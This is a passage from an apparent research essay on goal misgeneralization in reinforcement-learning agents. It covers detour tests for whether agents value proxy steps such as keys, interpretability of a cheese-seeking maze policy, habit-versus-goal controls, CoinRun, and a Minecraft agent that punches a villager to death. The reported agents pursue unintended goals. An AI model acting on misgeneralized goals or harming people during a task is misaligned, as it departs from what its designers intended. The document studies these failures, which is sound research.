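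Interventions like these can mislead if they produce activations that never occur in ordinary play, because the agent may then change direction for reasons unrelated to how it normally chooses a target. This is a serious concern for the experiments that added a number to a whole layer. It also applies to the experiments that changed a channel at a single position, where most of the successful values were more extreme than 99.9% of normal activations. The experiments that set regions to zero are stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range, though zeros around an uncollected key may be an unusual pattern. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one small network, and the roles of individual channels changed somewhat during training.

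The researchers also used simple classifiers to find out what information each layer contained. A classifier applied to the third layer identified the agent's current target with 99% accuracy, but the agent's direction of movement with only 64%. Accuracy for direction peaked at 67% in a later layer that contained less information about the target. The network therefore seems to identify a target first and then compute how to reach it.

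This is evidence against the most sceptical view of such agents, that the network only links positions to moves and contains nothing resembling a goal. It doesn't show that the agent values the blue key for its own sake, because an agent that wanted the key only to reach the gem would also need to represent the key as its current target. If anything, activations that change as the agent completes each stage fit a learned sequence better than a separate attachment to each key.

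### How the three games compare

The three games differ in what the agent could tell about the step and in how well a fixed order of actions explains the result.

| Game | Could the agent tell that the step was useless? | Does a fixed order explain the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests | Only by comparing the keys it held with the chests left, and the original agent seems to have misread the keys it held | Yes: collect all the keys, then open the remaining chests |
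| Monster grid | It could see that there were no monsters, but not that they wouldn't return | Poorly, because the agent has to react to moving monsters |
| Heist | It could see that there were no locks, but in training every key had come with one | Yes, and better than a general liking for keys |

The monster grid is the best evidence that an agent can acquire something like a value for a step that earned no points. However, a habit of moving towards any nearby shield could produce the same behaviour. Unlike keys, shields also prevented losses directly, often within a few moves, so an agent could learn their worth without connecting them to a distant goal. The result is therefore weaker evidence that value spreads back along a long sequence of steps, which is mainly what Udell's question about the journey and the destination concerns.

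Heist has the longer sequence, and an experimenter could vary the order of its locks between training levels, so that the agent sometimes needs the red key first and sometimes the green one. A memorized sequence of colours would often fail, so the agent would have to work out from each maze which key to fetch. The experimenter could then put the agent in the cross-shaped maze without locks.

With the locks removed, an agent that had learned to use keys only to get past locks should go straight to the gem. If it still fetched a key first in most trials, and took the nearest one whatever its colour, a general attraction to keys would explain this much better than a learned sequence would. The experimenter would still have to check that the agent had noticed the missing locks. One way would be to put a single lock in a dead-end side passage in half of the trials, and see whether moving it into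 the path to the gem changes how often the agent fetches the matching key. If the agent fetches that key equally often wherever the lock is, or when there is no lock, it is probably responding to the key alone.

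## Detours and forced choices

Removing a lock can show that an agent still fetches the useless key, but not how much it values the key. The detour test can measure this because the experimenter can vary the extra distance the agent must travel to get the key. Udell proposed the test in a comment under the *Team Shard Status Report*.

### What a detour shows, and what a refusal shows

Counting an agent's proxies by its detours requires assuming both that an agent that detours for a key cares about keys and that an agent that never does so doesn't care about them. The comment makes only the first claim. Its statement that an agent that hasn't come to value a proxy will never detour for it is just the contrapositive of that claim. To show that an agent values only a few proxies, an experimenter also needs the second claim, to infer from the agent's refusals to detour that it doesn't care about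 the others.

Neither claim always holds. Suppose an agent values yellow objects and the key happens to be yellow. It will detour for the key, but it would go just as far for a yellow brick and would ignore a grey key. The detour therefore shows only that the agent values some feature of the key. Even that conclusion fails if the agent is repeating a memorized sequence, as the Heist agent may have been when it fetched the blue key first.

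An agent that refuses a detour to reach something may still value it. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right-hand part of a maze, and it often heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) describes one maze in which the mouse goes four squares out of its way for the cheese, and another in which it won't go two. Someone who tested only the second maze would have concluded that the mouse doesn't care about cheese.

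### Working out what the key is worth

An agent may also refuse a detour to the key only because the detour would delay the gem too much. In the key-and-gem grid, an experimenter can calculate how much value the agent would lose through the delay. Suppose the room is open and has no door, the gem is ten moves away, and the game ends when the agent reaches it. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.95, the value Brown and Young (2026) used for agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Reaching the gem is worth 1 to the agent, and picking up the key is worth an unknown amount k.

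As before, a reward one move away counts in full, so going straight to the gem is worth 0.95⁹ = 0.630. If the key is four moves away and the gem is ten moves beyond it, fetching the key first is worth

k × 0.95³ + 0.95¹³ = 0.857k + 0.513

The detour is worth making if this value is at least 0.630, which requires k to be at least 0.14. If the key is six moves away and the gem is twelve moves beyond it, the detour is worth 0.774k + 0.418, so k must be at least 0.27. An agent that fetches the key when it is four moves away, but not when it is six moves away, therefore values the key at between 0.14 and 0.27 of a gem. Testing the agent with the key five moves away and the gem eleven moves beyond it, where the threshold is about 0.20, roughly halves that range.

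For any layout, the threshold is

k ≥ γ^(d − a) − γ^b

where d is the direct distance to the gem, a is the distance to the key and b is the distance from the key to the gem. The number of extra moves doesn't settle the matter alone. A four-move detour implies a value of at least 0.12 if the key is next to the agent, but 0.18 if it is nine moves away, because the agent has to wait longer for the key.

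The game ends at the gem. This matters because the agent could otherwise take the gem and come back for the key. With the key four moves from the start and ten from the gem, the minimum value at which the agent would fetch the key first would rise from 0.14 to 0.24. An agent that valued the key at 0.2 would take the gem first, and an experimenter who stopped watching then would record that it had refused the key.

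The result also depends heavily on the discount factor. The same detour, with the key at four moves, implies a value of at least 0.18 if the agent discounts by 0.9, but only 0.004 if it discounts by 0.999. A trained policy may not weigh delay at the rate used in training, so the experimenter should measure its discounting separately, for example by training the agent with two gems, one worth 1 and the other 0.5, and ending the game when it reaches either one. At a discount factor of 0.95, the agent should choose the less valuable gem only when that gem is at least 14 moves closer. If it starts choosing that gem at five moves closer, it discounts delay much more heavily than the training rate implied, and the estimates of k need correcting.

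### Allowing for noisy choices

Trained agents often choose differently in repeated games, so a single detour proves little. A common way to model this is a logistic rule:

probability of the detour = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T))

Here D is the value of the detour minus the value of going straight to the gem, and T sets how random the choices are. When D is zero, the agent takes each route half the time. The table shows how often two agents would fetch the key when T = 0.05.

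| Moves to the key, then to the gem | Agent that values only the gem | Agent that values the key at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 10 | 9% | 75% |
| 5, then 11 | 3% | 48% |
| 6, then 12 | 1% | 24% |

The agent that cares only about gems still makes the shortest detour in about one game in eleven, so the experimenter has to compare frequencies. If the discount factor is known, the frequencies in two layouts are enough to solve for k and T, and a third layout can test the model. For example, an agent that makes the shortest detour in 75% of games and the longest in 24% should make the middle one in about 48%. If it made the middle one in 90%, no fixed value for the key would explain its choices.

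### Cheese or corner

The mouse doesn't choose as if it placed a fixed value on cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the same agent in detail. During training, the mouse started at the bottom left of the maze, and the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the game. The network controlling the mouse received an image of the whole maze at every move and had no memory.

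The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They looked for the fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate. Because these mazes have no loops, the mouse can't head for both after that point. They ran 10,000 mazes and discarded those that had no such fork or still had the cheese in its training region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

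A statistical model based on three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would succeed. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was longer. For each distance, the table shows the model's accuracy without it and how many of 13 networks, trained with cheese regions of different sizes, showed the same relationship.

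| Distance | Accuracy without it | Networks with the same relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Fork to cheese, along the path | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Fork to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

An agent that discounts future reward should care about the length of the path, since that determines the delay. The other two effects are harder to explain. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese has no bearing on how long the mouse must walk. Turner had predicted this effect before the project began, reasoning from shard theory that the mouse's attraction to cheese should be strongest in situations that look like those in which it had been rewarded. But the evidence for this effect is the weakest of the three, because the two distances from the fork are closely correlated (0.89), and Turner and colleagues report that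 the straight-line distance stopped helping in some analyses of a second batch of mazes.

The cheese's distance from the corner has a much stronger effect, and it is the opposite of what simple fixed values would produce. When the cheese is close to the fork but far from the corner, the corner is also far from the fork. A discounting agent should then care less about the corner and choose the cheese more often, but the mouse chose it less often. This supports the idea that the mouse's interest in cheese depends on the context, although more complicated fixed values could also explain it. For example, an agent that valued every moment near the corner, and didn't know that eating the cheese ends the game, would also prefer cheese close to the corner.

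The study bears on Udell's question because the trip to the top right was a necessary part of the journey to the cheese in training, and the mouse often still made that trip when it led away from the cheese. The cheese could be on any free square in the region during training, so a mouse that simply went to the corner would usually have missed it. Turner argues that training therefore can't have selected only goals that earn the maximum reward by themselves.

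"The corner" only roughly describes what attracts the mouse, which often stops short of the corner square. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a later study of the same network, found that in an empty maze the mouse headed clearly for the top right only when it was near other edges or corners. In the middle, it had no obvious preferred direction. An experimenter who measured how much the mouse would give up to reach "the corner" would therefore be testing a goal that the mouse may not exactly value.

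### A desire for cheese, or a belief about it

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. They inspected a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. They found eleven channels whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved.

To test what these channels did, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's location, but not entirely, because the 11% would otherwise have been close to zero.

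The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. When they did this in channel 55, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went towards the corresponding place in the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. The researchers measured success by the average probability of each correct move along the shortest path to a target. In medium-sized mazes with no cheese, this was 0.65 with one channel changed and 0.70 with all eleven changed. Because the probabilities multiply, a mouse with a 0.70 chance of making each correct move would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn only about 3% of the time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

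Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why it wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. If a person's memory were changed so that they remembered leaving their wallet in the kitchen instead of on the desk, they would go to the kitchen, but their desire for the wallet would be the same.

Grietzer answered that several channels record the cheese's location, and each seems to start a slightly different computation that leads the mouse to the cheese under different conditions. Turner added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards a target that normally moves with the cheese. The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted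 that editing beliefs would give reliable control over an agent that made complicated plans.

The commenter's reading fits the experiments better. Changing the activation has much the same effect as moving the cheese, as one would expect if the activation recorded a location. In another experiment that supports this reading, the researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference, as one would expect if it indicated that cheese was present, since the mouse could already see the cheese. If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse keener.

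To isolate a desire, an experimenter would need to change how far the mouse will go for the cheese without changing the record of where the cheese is. The 2024 study suggests where to look. Simple classifiers could predict with near-perfect accuracy whether a maze contained cheese, using the activations from almost any layer. But the cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was fairly close. The cheese's effect on the later layers also faded with distance and had largely disappeared about four squares away diagonally.

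Success in the early layers is easy to explain, since the classifiers could use activations from the whole maze, including the cheese's position. But a classifier that used only the network's final scores for each move was still right about 90% of the time, so some information about the cheese seems to reach the output even when it is too weak to change the route. If so, a mouse that walks past distant cheese may have noticed it, and a detour test that used only distant cheese would give a false negative.

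### Choosing between two objects

Brown and Young tested far more agents and gave each a choice between two objects. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point and ended the game, and every other move lost 0.1. Twelve agents each learned a different combination of three colours and four shapes. The researchers then trained copies of these agents on each of eight second goals, which added 96 agents and brought the main analysis to 108. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze during at least part of their training, bringing the total to 298.

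For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, for a total of more than eight million games across all agents.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young scored each object separately for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players. The difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other, by the same kind of logistic rule as above. This is a demanding condition, since an agent that chooses A over B in 73% of games and B over C in 73% should choose A over C in 88%.

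The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent. That doesn't establish that they valued the objects for their own sake, because an agent that responds more strongly to things that look like its training goal would also have consistent scores. Because the scores average over mazes in which the objects were at different distances, they rank the objects but don't show how many extra moves an agent would make to reach one.

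Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Early preferences also survived later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to prefer crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and it learned little about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone. In some of these cases the agent's score didn't drop when the goal changed, because it already favored the new object.

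This supports the argument that an early motive can persist because later training has little error left to correct. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. It simulates training on a very simple agent with ten adjustable numbers, compared with 4.8 million in the real network. In this model, an object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value. Training on a goal raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed target, and changes every other feature's value in proportion to that feature's similarity to the goal. The researchers estimated these similarities from the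 agents' choices.

In a simplified calculation with their estimates, all values start at zero and the simulated agent trains fully on each goal. The target value is 1.43, at which the agent chooses the goal over doing nothing 81% of the time.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
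| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

After training on the red diamond, the simulated agent already values a red cross at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Training on the red cross has to add only 0.83 to reach the target, and part of that increase goes to red. The cross's final value is therefore 0.36 instead of 0.97. Training on the same two goals in the reverse order raises it to 0.82.

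The full model predicted the more popular object in about 88% of pairs, or 79% when the researchers excluded games in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last training goal did clearly worse, at 77% and 72%. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 87% and 79%. The history of training clearly matters, but the order of the goals explains only a little of the variation between agents. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two goals reasonably well.

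These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The preference for shapes may be a quirk of convolutional networks. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, so it can't represent an agent that values red crosses but not other red objects or other crosses.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that having many similar agents partly makes up for this. This holds for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training can have different colour preferences, so individual cases such as the blue diamond are less reliable.

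### The experiment nobody has run

Brown and Young tested features of a goal rather than steps towards one. When an agent reaches a red cross, it reaches the colour and the shape at the same moment, and the reward follows immediately. An agent gets a key several moves before the reward and earns nothing for it. Even the preferences that persisted after the goal changed were for objects that had once earned a reward directly.

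Other experiments have included keys but haven't measured how long a detour an agent would take to get one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded the average number of keys their agents carried. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, so taking the key required no detour.

A better experiment would train agents on the key-and-gem grid with a reward only for the gem. The left room would also contain a mug that does nothing. For half the agents, the key would look like a cross and the mug like a ring. The shapes would be swapped for the other half, so that a preference for crosses couldn't be mistaken for a preference for keys. A control group would train on the same grids with a gap in place of the door, so it would never need the key.

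In the test, every agent would play in an open room without a door, with the gem ten moves away and either the key or the mug off the direct path. The experimenter would vary the distances and use the logistic rule to estimate what each object is worth to the agent. Each group could have twenty agents with different seeds, and each agent could play 200 games per object in each of six layouts. That comes to 96,000 games, about 1% of the number Brown and Young ran.

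If agents value only the gem, the key and the mug should both be worth about nothing to them. If learning to use the key made it valuable, it should be worth more than the mug to the agents that needed it, but not to the control group. Suppose the estimates for the key are 0.15 in the group that needed it and 0.02 in the control group, and the estimate for the mug is 0.02 in both. It would be hard to attribute the difference to the key's appearance or to random wandering, but the experimenter would still have to show that the agents knew there was no door.

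Adding more steps would test how far value spreads back from the reward. The agent might have to pull a lever to uncover the key, then use the key to open the door. If the agent would give something up for each of the lever, the key and the open door, that would support the all-proxies hypothesis. If it would do so for only one of them, that would favour a few proxies. The maze results suggest testing each object both in surroundings like those in training and in unfamiliar ones. Before running the test, the experimenter should specify these surroundings and the smallest sacrifice that counts. Otherwise a supporter of the all-proxies hypothesis could explain away any refusal by saying the surroundings were wrong.

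## What else could explain the behaviour: habit, incompetence and misperception

An agent that goes out of its way for a useless key may value the key. Or it may be repeating a habit, heading for something else that usually lies in the same direction, failing at what it is trying to do, or mistaking the key for another object. Experiments have found cases of all four alternatives, and each needs its own control.

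### How psychologists detect a habit

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. While food keeps coming, the rat behaves the same either way. Psychologists tell the two explanations apart with a test called *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the food unattractive without involving the lever, then see whether the rat still presses.

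Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food by making them ill after they ate it, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food in the same way. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

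If the test had included food, the rats could have learned during it that pressing the lever now produced something nasty. Without food, they had to combine what they remembered about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The control group had been ill too, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

A rat acting from habit would have kept pressing. Adams reported in 1982 that much longer training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. But *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that animal experiments haven't always replicated this, and its own experiments on people found no such effect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people through longer practice. In *The degraded contingency test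 fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later less likely, which resembles making a step useless. People who had practised for three days cut back their pressing as much as people who had practised less. So long training alone isn't enough reason to assume that an agent acts from habit.

A weak devaluation can also make purposeful behaviour look like habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that this explains some of the confusing results in people. Experimenters usually devalue a snack by having people eat a lot of it, but they can't force anyone to eat, and some people are embarrassed to overeat. Someone who still wants the snack will keep pressing for it, and the experimenter will wrongly record a habit. An experimenter can also mistake a grid agent's behaviour for habit when the agent hasn't registered that the door is missing.

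In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that became ill after eating sugar pellets ate far fewer of them, so the devaluation had worked. When no pellets came, they pressed the levers as much as healthy rats did, but once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the healthy rats. They had the aversion all along, but it didn't affect their pressing until the pellets arrived, as one would expect of a habit.

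### Out-of-date predictions

An agent can also go wrong in a way that lies between habit and planning. It might store a prediction of where each situation leads, and look up what those places are currently worth when it has to choose. Researchers call the stored predictions a *successor representation*, and the value of a situation s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is how often the agent expects to visit s′ after s, counting later visits for less, and R(s′) is the reward there. Such an agent adapts at once when a reward changes. It doesn't adapt when the route changes, because M is out of date until the agent has travelled the new route from the start.

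*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test that can detect this. People first see two sequences of three pictures. Suppose A1, A2, A3 ends in 10 points and B1, B2, B3 ends in 1 point. They then see the sequences starting from A2 and B2, with one of two changes. In *reward revaluation*, A3 and B3 swap points, so B3 gives 10. In *transition revaluation*, A3 and B3 swap places, so B2 leads to A3 and its 10 points. Either change makes B1 the better starting picture, and the experimenter then asks people which starting picture they prefer.

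| What the learner stores | After the rewards change places | After the third pictures change places |
|---|---|---|
| The total value of each starting picture | Still prefers A1 | Still prefers A1 |
| Where each starting picture eventually leads | Switches to B1 | Still prefers A1 |
| Each single step, from which it plans afresh | Switches to B1 | Switches to B1 |

When 58 people played twenty games of this kind, their preferences shifted most after reward revaluation, less after transition revaluation, and least in control games where nothing changed. People therefore seem to combine stored predictions with some planning. A second experiment, in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, gave the same pattern. It also included games where a large new reward changed which way people should turn in the second room. People adapted to this about as poorly as they did to a changed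 route, so they weren't simply slower to learn about routes than about rewards.

Removing the door from the key-and-gem grid changes the route to the gem, so the agent no longer needs the key. An agent that values only gems could still fetch the key if it relies on a stored prediction that picking up the key leads to the gem. To detect this, the experimenter would also have to run a test that keeps the door but makes the gem worthless. If the agent fetches the key when the door is missing but not when the gem is worthless, it is probably relying on an out-of-date prediction rather than valuing keys.

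### Devaluing a gem

Making a gem worthless to a trained network is harder than putting a rat off its food. A rat goes on learning, so one bout of illness after eating is enough. A game-playing agent has usually stopped learning before the test. If the designer changes the gem's reward from 1 to −1 after training, the agent's observations stay the same, and it will fetch the key and the gem as before. This wouldn't show that it acts from habit, because, like a rat that hasn't yet tasted its poisoned food, it has had no sign of the change.

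One solution is to make the change visible. During training, the agent could play some games in open rooms where bright gems earn 1, grey gems earn nothing, and a coin earns 0.3. The layouts with a key and a door would contain only bright gems. In the test, the gem behind the locked door would be grey, and the left room would contain both the key and a coin. An agent that values the key only as a way to reach a bright gem should go straight to the coin. The experimenter should first check that the agent ignores grey gems in open rooms, as the rat researchers checked that their rats no longer wanted the pellets.

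The other solution is to use an agent that can learn during a game because it has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input. The experimenter could let it reach a gem that earns nothing, then see whether it fetches the key the next time. But its training must have included many changes in what earns reward. Shah and colleagues' agent received its rewards as an input and still followed an unreliable partner, because it had never needed to check its partner's reliability in training.

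Devaluing the gem cannot distinguish a habit of fetching keys from a terminal value for keys, because the agent still fetches the key in both cases. But a habit ties an action to a situation, so an agent with a habit may turn left at the usual place even when the key is on the right, or walk into a new wall that blocks its usual path. An agent that pursues the key should find another way round, and should stop going for the key when it is too far away. The experimenter can test this with new starting positions, new walls and detours of different lengths.

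### Which goal the CoinRun agent pursued

Even when an agent is clearly pursuing a goal, an experimenter can misidentify it. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. When the coin wasn't in its usual place at the end of the level, the agent generally ran past it.

But a coin often lies on the agent's path, so the researchers used an invisible coin to measure how often an agent would collect one by accident. If that happened in 40% of levels, for example, an agent that ignored coins should miss 60% of the visible ones. The real agent missed fewer visible coins than this baseline predicted.

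The coin therefore seems to have attracted the agent weakly. If so, the agent had learned to seek at least two things, coins and running right, which fits Udell's few-proxies hypothesis better than the idea that it had learned only to run right. But a visible object in an unexpected place might also change when the agent jumps, and so cause more collisions without attracting it. Putting a worthless box in some levels would help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent ran into boxes as often as coins, the coins would have no special attraction.

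Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins. A reader commenting on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), put the reduction at about two-thirds and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of such levels grew. The researchers counted these failures separately from games in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, which matters because an agent that dies early also fails to collect the coin.

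The result doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, because the wall is on the right in every level. The critic's estimates suggested it was heading for the wall. On 950 images from different stages of a level, they were much higher at the end than anywhere else, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. But when the wall was passable, the agent ran straight through it.

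The critic influenced the policy only during training, when moving right always meant approaching the wall. A researcher who relied on the critic alone would have identified the wrong goal.

"Moving right" might be either a goal or a habit. An agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end should go left for a while if that is the only way there, whereas an agent with a habit of pressing the right arrow would get stuck. This test would be fair only if the agent had learned to turn back in other situations.

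jbkjr and Langosco also looked inside a CoinRun network, with a less clear result. Other researchers had found a feature in it that responded to coins, and the critic seemed to give coins a positive value. When the coins were in random places, the same tools generally showed no positive value for them, and coins turned up in several features, mixed with saws and coloured ground. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the original analysis, pointed out in a comment that the network had learned on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from a later version without the grey squares in the top left corner of the screen. The test had changed two things at once and was stranger than its designers had realised. Hilton had no doubt, though, that the agent was trying to get to the end of the level.

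### Telling incompetence from a goal

Sometimes an agent's behaviour serves no goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to measure this, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. They call a system a *device* if a rule that links what it observes to what it does describes it better. It is an *agent* if a goal describes it better, together with the assumption that it usually makes the best move towards that goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

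P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed moves averaged over the candidate goals, and D is their probability averaged over the candidate rules. Each average gives more weight to the goals or rules that seemed more plausible at the start.

The measure allows for mistakes by averaging over every possible error rate. Suppose there are four possible moves at each step and only one is best for reaching the gem. If the agent's goal is to reach the gem, a sequence of ten perfect moves has a probability of 1/11, and a particular sequence with one mistake has a probability of 1/330. If the moves were random, any particular sequence of ten would have a probability of about one in a million.

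Orseau and colleagues tested the measure on a triangle moving around a maze with four coloured balloons. The measure classified running in circles and turning at every wall as the behaviour of a device. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, so inefficiency didn't count heavily against having a goal. The measure gave a 0.92 probability that random moves came from a device, although neither description fitted them well.

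In another case the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. The researchers found that a rule described this better than an agent with a fixed goal did, but an agent whose goal could occasionally change described it better still. A grid agent that fetches the key and then goes to the gem would probably also look like an agent that changed goals. The measure could show that it pursued the key for a while, but not whether it wanted the key as a means or for its own sake.

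Langosco and colleagues used the measure to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour there fits a goal better than a rule. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path.

| Path | Intended goal | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the usual goal square | In its usual place | 0.9999 |
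| Shortest route to the usual goal square | Moved elsewhere | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | Moved elsewhere | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a route it has memorized | In its usual place, but with a new start | 0.0674 |

The measure therefore separates a policy that competently goes to the wrong place from one that is lost. But simple programs generated these paths to imitate the different kinds of failure, so the experiment shows that the measure works on clear cases but doesn't show whether it works on a trained network.

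The calculation requires the likely behaviour for every candidate goal, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A 20-by-20 grid has at most 400 squares that could be the goal. An agent that might value any combination of 20 proxies has about a million possible goals, even if it values each proxy either fully or not at all. Langosco and colleagues mention training a new agent on each candidate reward function to see how it behaves, but call this intractable. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so a million runs would take about 3,400 years on the same processor. They add that it is hard to choose sensible starting weights for the goals.

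The answer also depends on which rules are considered. In the grid, a rule could use only the agent's last move and the type of square in front of it. No such rule can represent a memorized tour of the whole maze, so the measure might classify an agent following such a tour as having a goal. If any rule is allowed, every trained network counts as one, so Orseau and colleagues give less weight to longer descriptions. They mention AlphaGo's move-choosing network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. Written as a rule, the network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

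A simpler check, which is often enough, is to place the key and the gem in the same room one at a time before offering the agent a choice between them. Suppose the agent reaches the key in 95% of these games but the gem in only 60%, because it tends to get stuck in the corner where the gem lies. If it then collects the key more often when both are present, the reason may be poor navigation rather than a preference for the key.

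### The villager and the yellow gem

An agent can also seem to have an alarming goal when it has only misperceived an object. Networks often recognise objects by accidental features, so Jucys and colleagues tested whether the Minecraft agent would mistake a villager for a tree. The agent sometimes attacked villagers who happened to be standing under leaves, but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then used four invisible blocks to hold a villager in brown clothes in place, and put leaves and logs above its head. In roughly 30% of games the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

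Several details suggest that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. From a distance, its decisions seem to depend more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk. In one game, the agent opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping wood, although it had collected nothing. When the researchers let the agent attack only if its probability of attacking was at least 99%, it left the villager alone but still chopped down a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, before getting stuck trying to dig through grass. The network must therefore have distinguished the villager from a real trunk to some extent, though not enough to prevent the attacks.

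Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but the agent may have kept its goal of getting wood and been wrong about where to find it. An experimenter could check by showing the agent the same villager in the open, a villager in different colours under the leaves, and leaves with nothing beneath them. Misperception is the better explanation if the agent attacks only when something brown stands under leaves, but not if it attacks villagers in the open just as often.

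Misperception can also produce what looks like a preference. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent on a yellow line, and it then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. jbkjr and Langosco describe a version in which the agent trained on a yellow gem and then almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In both versions the agent followed colour instead of shape.

An agent that chooses the yellow gem over the red line may hardly have seen the line, rather than valuing yellow more than the right shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents differ in whether they detect yellow through the image's red or green channel. An agent that relied on green alone would see the gem clearly but could overlook the line, so it wouldn't be choosing between them. The experimenter can check for this by putting the red line in the maze by itself. Choosing the gem reflects a real preference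 if the agent goes straight to the line in this test, but not if it wanders around.

### Whether strange tests reveal values at all

A sceptic could accept all these controls and still reject the method. Training determines what an agent does in situations like those it trained on. The sceptic could argue that in a strange enough situation, the agent's behaviour shows how the network extrapolates rather than what the agent valued in training. jbkjr and Langosco support part of this argument. They write that if the training reward has no straightforward generalization, the network's inductive biases determine what it will pursue.

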